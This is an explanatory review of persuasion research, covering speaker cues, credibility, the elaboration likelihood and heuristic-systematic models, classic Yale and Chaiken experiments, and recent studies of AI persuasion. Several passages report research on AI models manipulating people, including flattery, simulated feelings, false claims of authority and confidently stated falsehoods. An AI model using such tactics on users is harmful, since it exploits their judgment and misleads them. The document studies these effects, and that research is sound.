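# Speaker Cues in Persuasion: Credibility, Likability, Attractiveness and Speed, and What They Imply for Persuasive AI

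## Speakers, messages and how persuasion is tested

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what people believe, feel or do, without forcing them. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, and one of their oldest questions is how much its success depends on the speaker and how much on what the speaker says. The question now also applies to AI systems, which give advice and make arguments in text, in synthetic voices and through animated faces.

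Suppose two groups of people hear the same two-minute talk, which argues that adults should stop eating three hours before bed because late meals raise blood sugar overnight. The host tells one group that the speaker is a physician and the other that she is a film critic. If the groups' views then differ by more than chance would explain, the introduction caused the difference. The talk's claims, reasons and evidence are its *message content*. The speaker's profession is a *speaker cue*, a feature of the speaker or the delivery that can change a listener's mind without adding a reason. Looks, charm, accent and pace are also speaker cues. An *attitude* is a person's favourable or unfavourable view of something, here late meals, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with a statement. *Attitude change* is the shift in that rating caused by the message.

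Aristotle made much the same distinction in his *Rhetoric* in the fourth century BC. He separated persuasion through the speaker's character (*ethos* in Greek) from persuasion through the audience's emotions and through the argument itself, and he thought character was perhaps the most effective of the three. Listeners believe a speaker who seems to have good sense, good moral character and goodwill. Aristotle chose these qualities by considering why people give bad advice. An adviser may be mistaken, may know the truth but be too dishonest to say it, or may be sensible and honest but not care enough about the listeners to recommend the best course. Modern researchers use similar categories, which they call expertise, trustworthiness and warmth. But Aristotle thought speakers should convey their character through what they say, not rely on an existing reputation. He would therefore have excluded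 the host's introduction from the art of rhetoric, though psychologists later made such introductions one of their main tools for studying persuasion.

Carl Hovland of Yale did more than any other psychologist to bring the study of persuasion into the laboratory. During the Second World War he led a US War Department section that evaluated training programmes and films for American troops. He then founded the Yale Communication and Attitude Change Program, which ran for more than fifteen years, until his death in 1961. It had support from the Rockefeller Foundation and a staff of over thirty coworkers and students. According to Shepard's *Carl Iver Hovland* (1998), they tested the effects of the source's credibility, the order of the arguments, whether a message gave one side or both, whether it stated its conclusion outright, how much fear it aroused, the listener's self-esteem and the time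 since the message. A psychology textbook from eCampusOntario summarises the programme's question as "who says what to whom", where speaker cues belong to the "who".

### The standard experiment

In one wartime finding, viewers who took an Army film for propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought its purpose was to inform. Distrust of the source might explain the difference, but Hovland and Weiss (1951) pointed out in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that some people are suspicious of mass media in general and may be hard to persuade whoever is speaking. To separate these explanations, they gave students identical articles under different bylines.

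In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to groups so that people who are suspicious, tired or already in agreement are spread evenly, apart from chance differences. They keep the message the same and vary the speaker. They also include a control group, which receives no message or one on an unrelated subject, to estimate what attitudes would have been without the message. Without this group, they could learn that the physician was more persuasive than the critic, but not whether the critic persuaded anyone.

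In an invented example, 600 people take part in the late-meals experiment, 200 to a group, and afterwards rate their agreement with the talk's conclusion from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, the critic's listeners 54 and the physician's listeners 60. The talk therefore raised agreement by 4 points when a critic gave it and by 10 when a physician did. The 6-point difference between the speakers is the effect of the cue. The 10 points are the combined effect of the speaker and the message, so quoting them as the effect of a medical title overstates it by two thirds.

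Researchers often report such shifts in percentage points, though the same phrase can describe a share of people. Hovland and Weiss counted cases, and found that a net 23.0% moved towards the article's position under the trusted bylines and 6.6% under the distrusted ones. This gap of 16.4 percentage points doesn't measure how far any one student moved. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) compares a shift of about 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale to going from mildly opposing beer to being lukewarm about it.

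Differences in points are also hard to compare across studies, because one team may use a 100-point scale and another a 7-point scale. The *standardised effect size d* solves this by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 20, then d = 6 / 20 = 0.30. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen person who heard the physician will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who heard the critic about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

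Other studies report a *correlation r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.30 becomes an r of about 0.15. Squaring it gives 0.02, so the introduction accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings across the two groups. Researchers also use r in studies that don't assign listeners to groups, for instance to relate how credible listeners find a speaker to how much they agree with her. Those correlations need more careful interpretation, since people may rate a speaker as more credible because they have come to agree with her.

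A second sample of 600 people would not give exactly 6 points again. The *95% confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. The standard error of the difference here is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 6, from 2.1 to 9.9. The cue probably has an effect, but it could be small or fairly large. With only 50 people in each group, the same 6-point difference would have an interval from −1.8 to 13.8. Because that interval includes zero, the study could not rule out that the title made no difference, but it could not rule out a large effect either. A report of "no significant difference" from a small study often means only that the study was too imprecise to tell these possibilities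 apart.

The measured effect of persuasion also depends on what the control group did. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, who rated a belief from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and then gave their final view. Some discussed the topic with an AI model, while the control group turned over static information cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading, which is probably less than it would add to no reading at all.

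### Where a cue ends and content begins

The definition of a speaker cue includes the words "without adding a reason", which are hard to apply because a speaker's title can itself be evidence. Most listeners cannot check a physician's claim about blood sugar, but they can reason that physicians are usually right about such things, so this one probably is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* reads Aristotle in a similar way. When nothing else decides the case, the audience judges that a suggestion from a credible person is itself credible.

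If the physician recommends a film, her title may still impress people, but it is not evidence that the film is good, whereas the critic's title is. The same cue can therefore be a good reason for belief or a worthless one, depending on the claim, and a person who responds to a cue is not necessarily being irrational. The title is a speaker cue in both cases because it doesn't change the talk's claims or reasons.

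That suggests a rough test, which is whether the feature could change while every claim and reason in the transcript stayed the same. A title, face, accent or speaking pace could, but the answer is much less clear for some features of language.

People more often judge a statement true when it is easy to read, even if the only change is from faint type to high-contrast type, which gives no reason to believe it. Rewriting a muddled paragraph clearly may also make it feel truer, but it lets readers follow an argument they would otherwise have missed, so comparing the two versions does not separate these effects.

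Confident phrasing also changes both the message and the impression of the speaker. "Late meals raise blood sugar" is a stronger claim than "late meals may raise blood sugar", and it suggests a speaker who knows the subject. A firm tone of voice can give that impression without changing the words, but in writing, the more confident wording also makes the claim stronger. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat language models' tendency to state false or nonsensical things with assurance as a kind of fake expertise.

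The number of arguments in a message can also serve as a cue. A listener who weighs eight arguments is responding to their content, but one who only notices that there are eight and concludes that there must be something in the position is using the number as a cue. Chaiken (1980) contrasted detailed processing of a message with reliance on simple rules of this kind, and the two-route models of persuasion build on the same contrast. A transcript can't show which kind of processing a listener used, because the words are the same in both cases. The number of arguments matters for AI because a language model can produce eight as easily as two.

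### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it includes manipulation. Simon reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for any influence on belief or action that a person can resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The wider definition fits the experiments better because a rating scale measures whether a belief changed, not how. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

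Exploiting a mental shortcut does not seem to be enough for manipulation, since almost every speaker cue would then qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a candidate who dresses up for a job interview. One good outfit is poor evidence of what the candidate is like from day to day, yet it would be odd to call dressing up manipulation. The entry also lists charm among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure short of coercion, but each definition misses some clear cases or includes innocent ones. Defining it as trickery, for example, can leave out charming someone into compliance, which need not involve any trick.

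For cues of expertise, though, the idea of trickery is a useful guide. If an actor claimed the physician's title, the cue would be the same and so, presumably, would the 6 points, but only the physician's listeners would be relying on something true about her. An experiment that varied only the title would produce the same figure for both speakers.

Warmth can also aid either rational persuasion or manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that trust and rapport make people more receptive to rational arguments but also easier to manipulate, and give the example of a chatbot with an avatar that offers factual arguments for greener transport. Researchers need to examine the method of influence separately from its effect. Akbulut and colleagues did this by counting how often the model used manipulative tactics, and found that the count did not consistently predict how successfully it changed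 people's beliefs and behaviour.

### Cues in text, voice and video

AI systems now talk to people through text, voice and video. Text alone can carry many cues. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness, flattery, agreement with the user, claims of shared interests, simulated feelings, a human name or role, the word "I" and false claims of authority. Voice adds pace, loudness and intonation. Video or an animated avatar adds gaze, facial expression, gesture and a face that the viewer may find more or less attractive.

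Each richer channel can keep the cues of the simpler ones, so an experimenter who compares a text chatbot with a talking avatar adds a voice and a face together and cannot tell which of them mattered. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) argues for testing them separately and describes software that animates an avatar using the audio from a commercial voice AI. Researchers can then add a face without otherwise changing the service. This is close to the Yale design, except that the model composes its replies during the conversation, so no two participants hear quite the same message. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) uses a broader comparison. Its experimenters randomly assigned people to one of four avatars, a text chatbot or no intervention, to compare their environmental attitudes and see whether perceived attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise were associated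 with any differences.

Adding more speaker cues does not necessarily increase influence. In *Future You* (2025), people interacted with an AI-generated version of their future selves by text, by voice or as an avatar. Hope rose by 0.33 to 0.37 points on the study's scale in all three groups, and no channel had an advantage. However, feeling more hopeful is different from agreeing with a message, and the reported statistics imply only about two dozen people in the text and voice groups, too few to rule out a real difference between the channels.

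## Involvement and the shift from speaker to content

By the 1970s, experiments had shown that an expert often persuaded people more than a non-expert with the same message, but sometimes did no better and occasionally did worse, as Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recall in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Around 1980, they and the psychologist Shelly Chaiken arrived at similar explanations. How much a speaker's title matters depends on how carefully the listener thinks about the message, and people think more carefully when they have a personal stake in the outcome, which psychologists call *involvement*. A listener with diabetes has good reason to work through the physician's claims about late meals and blood sugar, while someone with no health worries may just take her word for it.

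### The elaboration likelihood model

*Elaboration* is the amount of careful thought a person gives to a message's content. It includes checking claims against what one already knows, working out their implications and judging their merits for oneself. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct attitudes but cannot examine every message they meet, so they have to choose which ones to think through.

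People elaborate on a message only when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Motivation rises when the issue affects them, when they are personally responsible for judging it, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition* and measure with a questionnaire. Ability depends on what they already know, how clear the message is, how often they hear it and what else is competing for their attention. Speech that is too fast to follow could also reduce ability. A home buyer with a mortgage contract in a language he barely reads has plenty of motivation but little ability, and will probably rely on whether the broker seems honest.

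When the listener has enough motivation and ability, persuasion follows the *central route*, and the outcome depends on her own thoughts about the arguments. Mostly favourable thoughts move her attitude towards the message if she stores them in memory, while mostly unfavourable ones can move it away. When motivation or ability is low, persuasion follows the *peripheral route*, where a cue such as an expert speaker or a long list of arguments may shift her attitude without her examining the arguments. If no cue catches her attention, she keeps the attitude she had.

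Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the two routes with two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to what he knows. The other hasn't studied and chooses answers by rules such as "a" is seldom the right answer. The second student may still be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the subject. A listener can also put effort into the peripheral route, for instance by working out that a speaker is arguing against her own interests and is therefore probably sincere.

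The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most listening falls between them. As elaboration increases, arguments influence listeners more and cues influence them less.

What counts as an argument also varies from person to person, because the model defines an argument as any information in the message that bears on what a particular person considers the merits of the case. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The riders are relevant information about the product for a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough. A teenager who doesn't smoke may take the twenty reasons only as a cue, because there are so many of them.

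### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken called careful examination of a message *systematic processing* and the use of simple rules *heuristic processing*. A *heuristic* is a rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right", "people generally agree with people they like" or "if most of the audience disapproves, something is wrong". These rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to use them when a mistake would matter little. In later versions of the model, people keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be, and they want more confidence when they have a personal stake.

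Systematic processing requires motivation and ability, much like the central route. Heuristic processing takes so little effort that it can happen almost automatically (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). But a listener can use a heuristic only if she has learned it, it comes to mind and she trusts it. A patient whose doctors have repeatedly misdiagnosed her may not believe that experts are usually right, and the physician's title would then do little to persuade her.

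People often treat the two models as one because they are so similar, but they differ in scope. Heuristic processing always involves a rule, while the peripheral route also includes influence without a rule, such as when people like a proposal more because they were eating something pleasant while reading about it. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) note in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that Chaiken herself objected to equating the two.

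The two models also differ on how thought and cues combine. Petty and Cacioppo emphasise a trade-off, in which cues lose influence as elaboration grows. In Chaiken's model, a person can process systematically and heuristically at once. The content may then override a cue it contradicts or add to the effect of a cue it agrees with, or the cue may affect how the person interprets the content. A personal stake could even make a cue *more* influential, because an involved listener looks harder for help in judging the message. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) cite a 1988 experiment in which an expert source had more influence on people strongly oriented towards certainty when the issue was personally relevant.

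In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) tested whether a cue can change how people interpret content. They gave people a description of a telephone answering machine and attributed it either to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or to a brochure from the discount store K-Mart. When the task seemed unimportant, only the source affected attitudes. When it seemed important and the description was clearly good or clearly bad, only the content did. When the task seemed important but the description was ambiguous, the source again affected attitudes, because it influenced how people interpreted the evidence. Such ambiguity is probably common outside the laboratory, where the evidence on most disputed questions is mixed.

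### One cue in several roles

Both models therefore allow the same feature of a speaker to work in different ways. Petty and Cacioppo made this a principle of theirs, and the physician's title can illustrate it:

- **A cue.** A listener who isn't thinking much about the talk accepts its conclusion because a physician gave it.
- **A reason.** A careful listener counts the physician's training as evidence for her claim. Good looks can be a reason too, if the speaker is selling a beauty product that she uses.
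- **A bias on thinking.** A careful listener gives a doubtful study the benefit of the doubt because a physician cited it.
- **A spur to think more.** A listener who is unsure whether the talk deserves her attention decides that it does.

In a 1983 experiment by Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher, which Kruglanski and Thompson describe, people examined arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive source. The attractive source gained more agreement than the unattractive one when the arguments were strong, but less when they were weak. An attractive speaker with weak arguments might therefore have been more persuasive if the audience had paid less attention to them.

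This principle can account for the contradictory findings of the 1970s, but a theory that allows a cue to help, hurt or do nothing is hard to refute. Its defenders have to establish which role a cue is playing without inferring it from the result they want to explain. One way is to vary the quality of the arguments as well as the speaker. If a speaker raises agreement with strong and weak arguments alike, she is either serving as a simple cue or biasing how people judge the arguments. If she widens the gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments, she is making people think more. Asking participants to list their thoughts can then help distinguish a simple cue from a bias, since only a bias should change what they think about the arguments.

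### The experiments of 1980 to 1984

Chaiken's first experiment used 183 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each expected to return to discuss an assigned topic. They then read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. For some students this was the topic they would discuss, which gave them a reason to get it right. The administrator either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature, and he gave either six arguments or two.

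Students who expected to discuss the topic shifted their opinions by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and by about 1.3 after two, while the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. The other students shifted by 2.6 points when the administrator was likable and by 1.2 when the administrator was unlikable, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference.

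The statistics only weakly support this apparent reversal. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not establish that the groups differ. That requires a test of the *interaction*, meaning whether the effect of likability (or of the number of arguments) changes with involvement. Neither interaction was significant (p = 0.25 and 0.24), so differences at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if involvement had no influence on these effects. The likability manipulation also affected more than likability. Students rated the administrator who praised them as more expert and trustworthy as well as more likable, and among the less involved students, his perceived expertise predicted opinion change but his attractiveness did not.

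Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did produce a significant interaction. Students read either one argument for trimesters from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one, and were told that the change might come in either 1981 or 1985. With the later date, the likable speaker's single argument shifted opinion by 4.7 points and the unlikable speaker's five by 2.2. With the earlier date, which made the issue more involving, the five arguments did slightly better, at 3.7 points against 2.8, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So involvement removed the likable speaker's advantage but did not clearly reverse it. Chaiken suspected that a single argument gave even the involved students too little information, so they relied on the speaker. She cited an earlier finding that credibility mattered only when a message contained little evidence.

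The number of arguments can serve as a cue, so these experiments could not show that involved students had thought about the arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) made this objection in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* and designed an experiment that kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality.

Researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted recorded policy statements rated for broadcast quality. All the students heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half were told that changes would take effect the following year, when the exam could apply to them, and half that changes were ten years away. The researchers attributed the statement to either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education,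 chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school. They also varied the strength of the arguments. The strong ones offered statistics and other data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The weak ones relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

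The table gives average attitudes to the exam in standard deviations, with zero as the average of everyone in the study. Eighteen students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| When changes would start | Arguments | Carnegie Commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

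On average across the rows and columns, strong arguments had an advantage over weak ones of about 1.1 standard deviations when the exam could affect the listeners, and about 0.3 when it could not. The Carnegie Commission's advantage over the high-school class was about 0.1 when the exam could affect them and 0.7 when it could not. Both interactions were significant, although the one for expertise only just reached the conventional threshold of p = 0.05.

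In the same experiment, only two of the eight groups differed reliably from the students who had heard no message, and both were made up of involved students who heard strong arguments. Among uninvolved students, the gap between the sources may exist as much because they dismissed the high-school class as because they deferred to the Carnegie Commission, but groups of about 18 are too small to settle this. Good arguments can evidently also make a speaker seem more expert. Strong arguments raised the rating of how qualified he seemed from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while the Carnegie label raised it from 5.7 to 6.8.

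Students recalled more of the strong arguments, but those who recalled more arguments were no more likely to agree. Petty and colleagues concluded that evaluating arguments matters more than memorising them.

Petty and Cacioppo used the exam again in 1984, varying both the number of arguments (three or nine) and their quality. According to a Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), students who expected the exam in ten years responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. For those who expected it the next year, quality mattered, and adding arguments increased persuasion if they were strong but reduced it if they were weak. This is the best evidence that people can take quantity itself as a cue, and they may do the same with AI systems that make many factual claims in a conversation.

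Similar patterns appear with other topics and audiences. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found that sports celebrities in a magazine advertisement had more influence on students who were less involved with the product, while argument quality had more influence on those who were more involved. In *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, Verplanken (1991) tested a message about the risks of burning coal for electricity on adults of various ages and educational backgrounds, outside the laboratory. Higher source credibility increased persuasion only among people with low involvement and a low need for cognition.

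These results are also a reason to be careful with older research on speakers. Persuasion researchers had traditionally used messages of little personal relevance to their participants, and Petty and colleagues suggest that this may explain why so many studies had found strong effects of speaker cues.

### Whether change through cues fades faster

Petty and Cacioppo first developed their model to explain why some attitude changes last and others don't. They predict that change through the central route will persist longer, resist counterarguments better and influence behaviour more. Someone who evaluates eight arguments relates each one to what she already believes about the issue. This makes her attitude easier to recall and gives her something to defend it with. She may also hold it more confidently because she knows she thought about it. Someone who relies on the speaker's title makes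 one simple inference, and has little to support her attitude once she forgets who the speaker was.

The prediction compares people who heard the same message and changed by the same amount, so it does not rule out lasting change through cues. Petty and Cacioppo expect that repetition can maintain such a change, as posters and repeated advertisements do. A person who has bought the product or voted for the candidate may then start to think seriously about that product or candidate, and form a lasting attitude that began with a cue.

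Chaiken tested whether the opinion changes lasted by having someone telephone her first group of students about ten days later for what appeared to be an unrelated opinion survey. Among students who had read the likable administrator's interview, the average shift fell from 2.6 points to 1.7 for those who were uninvolved. For involved students it went from 2.5 to 2.8, which is no reliable change. The difference in persistence between the two groups was statistically significant. However, the telephone survey used a 5-point scale, which Chaiken converted to match the original 15-point scale, so the initial and later figures are only roughly comparable.

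In a 1985 study, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker gave students either strong arguments from a prestigious source or weak arguments from an unprestigious one. After 10 to 14 days, the resulting difference in attitudes had lasted among involved students but not among the others. Kruglanski and Thompson object that the strong arguments always came from the prestigious source, so either the arguments or the source might explain the involved students' lasting attitudes.

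Chaiken's study has a related limitation, because she randomly assigned involvement but not the route by which people changed their minds. People who expected a discussion may have kept the topic in mind for the ten days, which could have made their opinions last regardless of how they formed them. The evidence fits the prediction, but it covers less than two weeks and doesn't isolate the cause.

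### Objections to the two routes

One long-standing objection concerns how researchers decide which arguments are strong. Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments from those that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and weak ones from those that had drawn mostly counterarguments. It is therefore unsurprising that people who think about the strong arguments have favourable thoughts and agree. The procedure cannot explain why an argument is strong, so it gives little help to anyone who wants to write one.

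The charge of circularity does not justify dismissing the experiments, though. The pretest establishes only that the arguments differ for people who examine them. The experiments tested whether that difference would shrink, and whether the source would matter more, when the exam was ten years away, and the pretest did not guarantee either result.

*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting a harder problem, which is that the usual materials mix argument strength with argument valence. Strength is how convincingly an argument supports its claim about a consequence, and valence is how desirable that consequence is. A convincing argument that the exam would add to students' workload would be strong in this sense but still put them off. If the "weak" messages also promise less attractive outcomes, involved students might be responding to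 what they stand to gain rather than to the quality of the reasoning. Many later experiments reused Petty and Cacioppo's materials, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes, so they would share this flaw.

Kruglanski and Thompson go further and deny that there are two routes. In their *unimodel*, speaker cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use them in the same way. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that the refrigerant freon should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, so she accepts the conclusion. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid and knows that Dr Smith is an expert, so he accepts it too. Both listeners combine a general belief with a particular fact, and Kruglanski and Thompson see no difference in kind between the two inferences.

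Kruglanski and Thompson had to explain why experiments kept finding that involvement affects cues and arguments differently. They argue that researchers had made the cues easier to process. They examined 13 prominent studies and judged that in every one the speaker cue took less effort than the arguments. The cue was usually shorter, and in most of the studies it also came first. An uninvolved person might stop after the easy part, which happened to be about the speaker.

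They and their colleague Spiegel then made the information about the speaker long. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page CV of a man named David Whittaker, followed by a letter in which he argued for the comprehensive exam. One version of the CV described work on university curricula, and the other described work on physical education in elementary schools. On a scale from −4 to 4, students whose own university might adopt the exam averaged 0.22 when the CV showed relevant expertise and −0.95 when they read the other CV. Expertise made no reliable difference for students who would be unaffected. This reverses the 1981 result, in which expertise mattered to the uninvolved students.

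In a second experiment, all the students were involved, and half had to remember a nine-digit number while reading. Expertise raised agreement among students who had no number to remember (0.71 against −0.74) but had no reliable effect on those who did. In a third experiment, which included a two-sentence version of the CV, distraction again seemed to weaken the effect of expertise, but the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.099).

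The older models can accommodate these results. Petty and Cacioppo had already allowed for complex cues and for speaker information that serves as a reason. A record of research on university curricula, for example, is a reason to trust someone's view of university exams. Chaiken had allowed involvement to increase heuristic processing. To that extent, the dispute is about whether to describe the same behaviour as one process or two. But the CV experiments do rule out the common simplification that involved people ignore the speaker. They may study the speaker closely if they have enough relevant information about the speaker.

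"Involvement" also has more than one meaning. Johnson and Eagly argue that three research traditions have defined it differently. An exam that a student may have to take involves outcomes, while abortion or gun control may involve a person's values. Earlier researchers had mostly found that involvement makes people harder to persuade. This seems plausible for cherished values, because people may think hard mainly to defend them. The evidence is uneven even for outcomes, and a dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes the findings as "somewhat unstable".

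### Pooled results and replications

Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, tested the prediction about argument quality. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people were motivated and able to think, as Petty and Cacioppo would expect. This supports the theory's claim about content but provides less evidence on whether speaker cues lose their influence. Pooling studies also cannot remove a flaw they share, such as using arguments that differ in valence as well as strength.

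In a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, people with a high need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than people with a low need did. Many Labs 3, a project published in 2016 that repeated ten psychology findings at 20 universities and online, tested this result with more than 3,000 participants but did not replicate it.

Luttrell, Petty and Xu replied in 2017 that the replication had changed the procedure in ways that could hide the effect, for example by using shorter messages. They randomly assigned people to the Many Labs procedure or to one they considered better, and found the interaction only with their own. The Many Labs researchers then repeated that comparison at nine sites. The interaction appeared with the improved procedure but was much smaller, and this time the two procedures did not differ reliably. The effect is probably real but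 weaker than the early studies implied. The dispute was about a personality trait, not assigned involvement, so it does not directly overturn the exam experiments. But those experiments had similarly small groups, so their effects may also be overstated.

### Testing engagement with language models

A person who argues back has to engage with a message more than someone who only reads it. Researchers have found this hard to study with human persuaders because their tone, expressions and arguments vary between conversations. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used language models instead in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

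*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments with nearly 3,700 American adults, one on immigration and one on what schools should teach. In both, an AI model argued against each participant's view. Some people read a generic paragraph, and others read one tailored to their personal details. A third group debated the model for six turns. The fourth had a six-turn conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, in which the model asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. The researchers checked that the core arguments were the same in all four groups.

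All four approaches shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with a control group. But Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that conversation or tailoring worked much better than the generic paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective.

This counts against the simple idea that getting people to engage more will persuade them more. It is weaker evidence against the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that extra thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If a conversation helps people recognize both the strong arguments and the weak ones, the two effects can cancel out. The participants were also thinking about political views they already held, and may have used the extra turns to defend them. A better test would vary the quality of the AI's arguments and check whether conversation increases the difference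 in persuasion between strong and weak ones. It would also measure attitudes again weeks later, because the elaboration likelihood model's clearest prediction in favor of engagement is that it makes attitude change last longer.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four language models in spring 2025. They discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Their convictions stayed fairly stable overall. Participants who reported being more persuaded tended to have a higher need for cognition and more trust in language models. We would expect the link with need for cognition if people were weighing good arguments, and the link with trust if they were relying on the source. The study cannot establish how much either process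 contributed, because the researchers measured these traits rather than assigning them, and participants judged their own change of mind.

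## Credibility of human speakers

Listeners who rely on the speaker rather than the arguments have to decide which speakers to believe. A speaker's *credibility* is how believable a listener judges them to be. Hovland's group at Yale divided credibility into two parts, and most researchers still do. *Expertise* is how well placed the speaker seems to be to know the truth, and *trustworthiness* is how likely they seem to be to tell it. Both are perceptions, so an impostor can have much more credibility than a real expert.

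### Expertise and trustworthiness

Suppose the physician who warns against late meals also owns a company that sells blood-sugar monitors. She probably knows the research, but her listeners can't tell whether she would describe it differently if she had nothing to sell. Her neighbour, who has no medical training and no product, stopped eating after seven, borrowed a monitor and says that his morning readings fell. People may be sure he is honest and still doubt his conclusion, because he could have changed other habits in the same month. Giving her more training or making him more honest would not resolve these doubts.

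Listeners seem to care a good deal about honesty. In a 1980 study, McGinnies and Ward varied a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness separately, and found that a trustworthy speaker persuaded people more than an untrustworthy one, whether or not he was an expert.

Speakers can gain trust by arguing against their own interest. If the physician says that everyone needs a monitor, her listeners can attribute her advice to the evidence or to the money alone. The money can't explain why she would say that most people don't need one, so the evidence becomes the most likely reason. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a convicted criminal who argued for weaker courts persuaded hardly anyone, but one who argued for stronger courts was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor.

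In 1978, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. Her background may have given her a slanted view of the facts (*knowledge bias*), or she may be unwilling to tell this audience what she thinks (*reporting bias*). A politician with business backing who calls for pollution controls counters the first suspicion, and one who calls for them in front of factory owners counters the second. In both cases, listeners found the speaker more persuasive than one who said what they expected. But taking an unwelcome position is evidence only of sincerity, and a sincere speaker may still not know the facts.

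### The 1951 experiment

Hovland and Weiss ran their study in an advanced history course at Yale. Students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which included questions on four current controversies and asked how trustworthy they found a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came to class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, each with its source named at the end. The students gave their opinions again right after reading and, without warning, four weeks later.

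Each article was attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For the article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. The other topics were the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the blame for a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had two versions that used much the same facts to reach opposite conclusions, so that neither kind of source was tied to one side of an issue.

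Only 61 students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 cases of one student reading one article. The net share of cases moving towards the article, given earlier as 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, varied widely between topics. For submarines the figures were 36.0% and zero. For cinemas the distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%). Each group had only about 30 cases, so some of this variation is probably chance. A gossip columnist may also have seemed a reasonable authority on cinemas.

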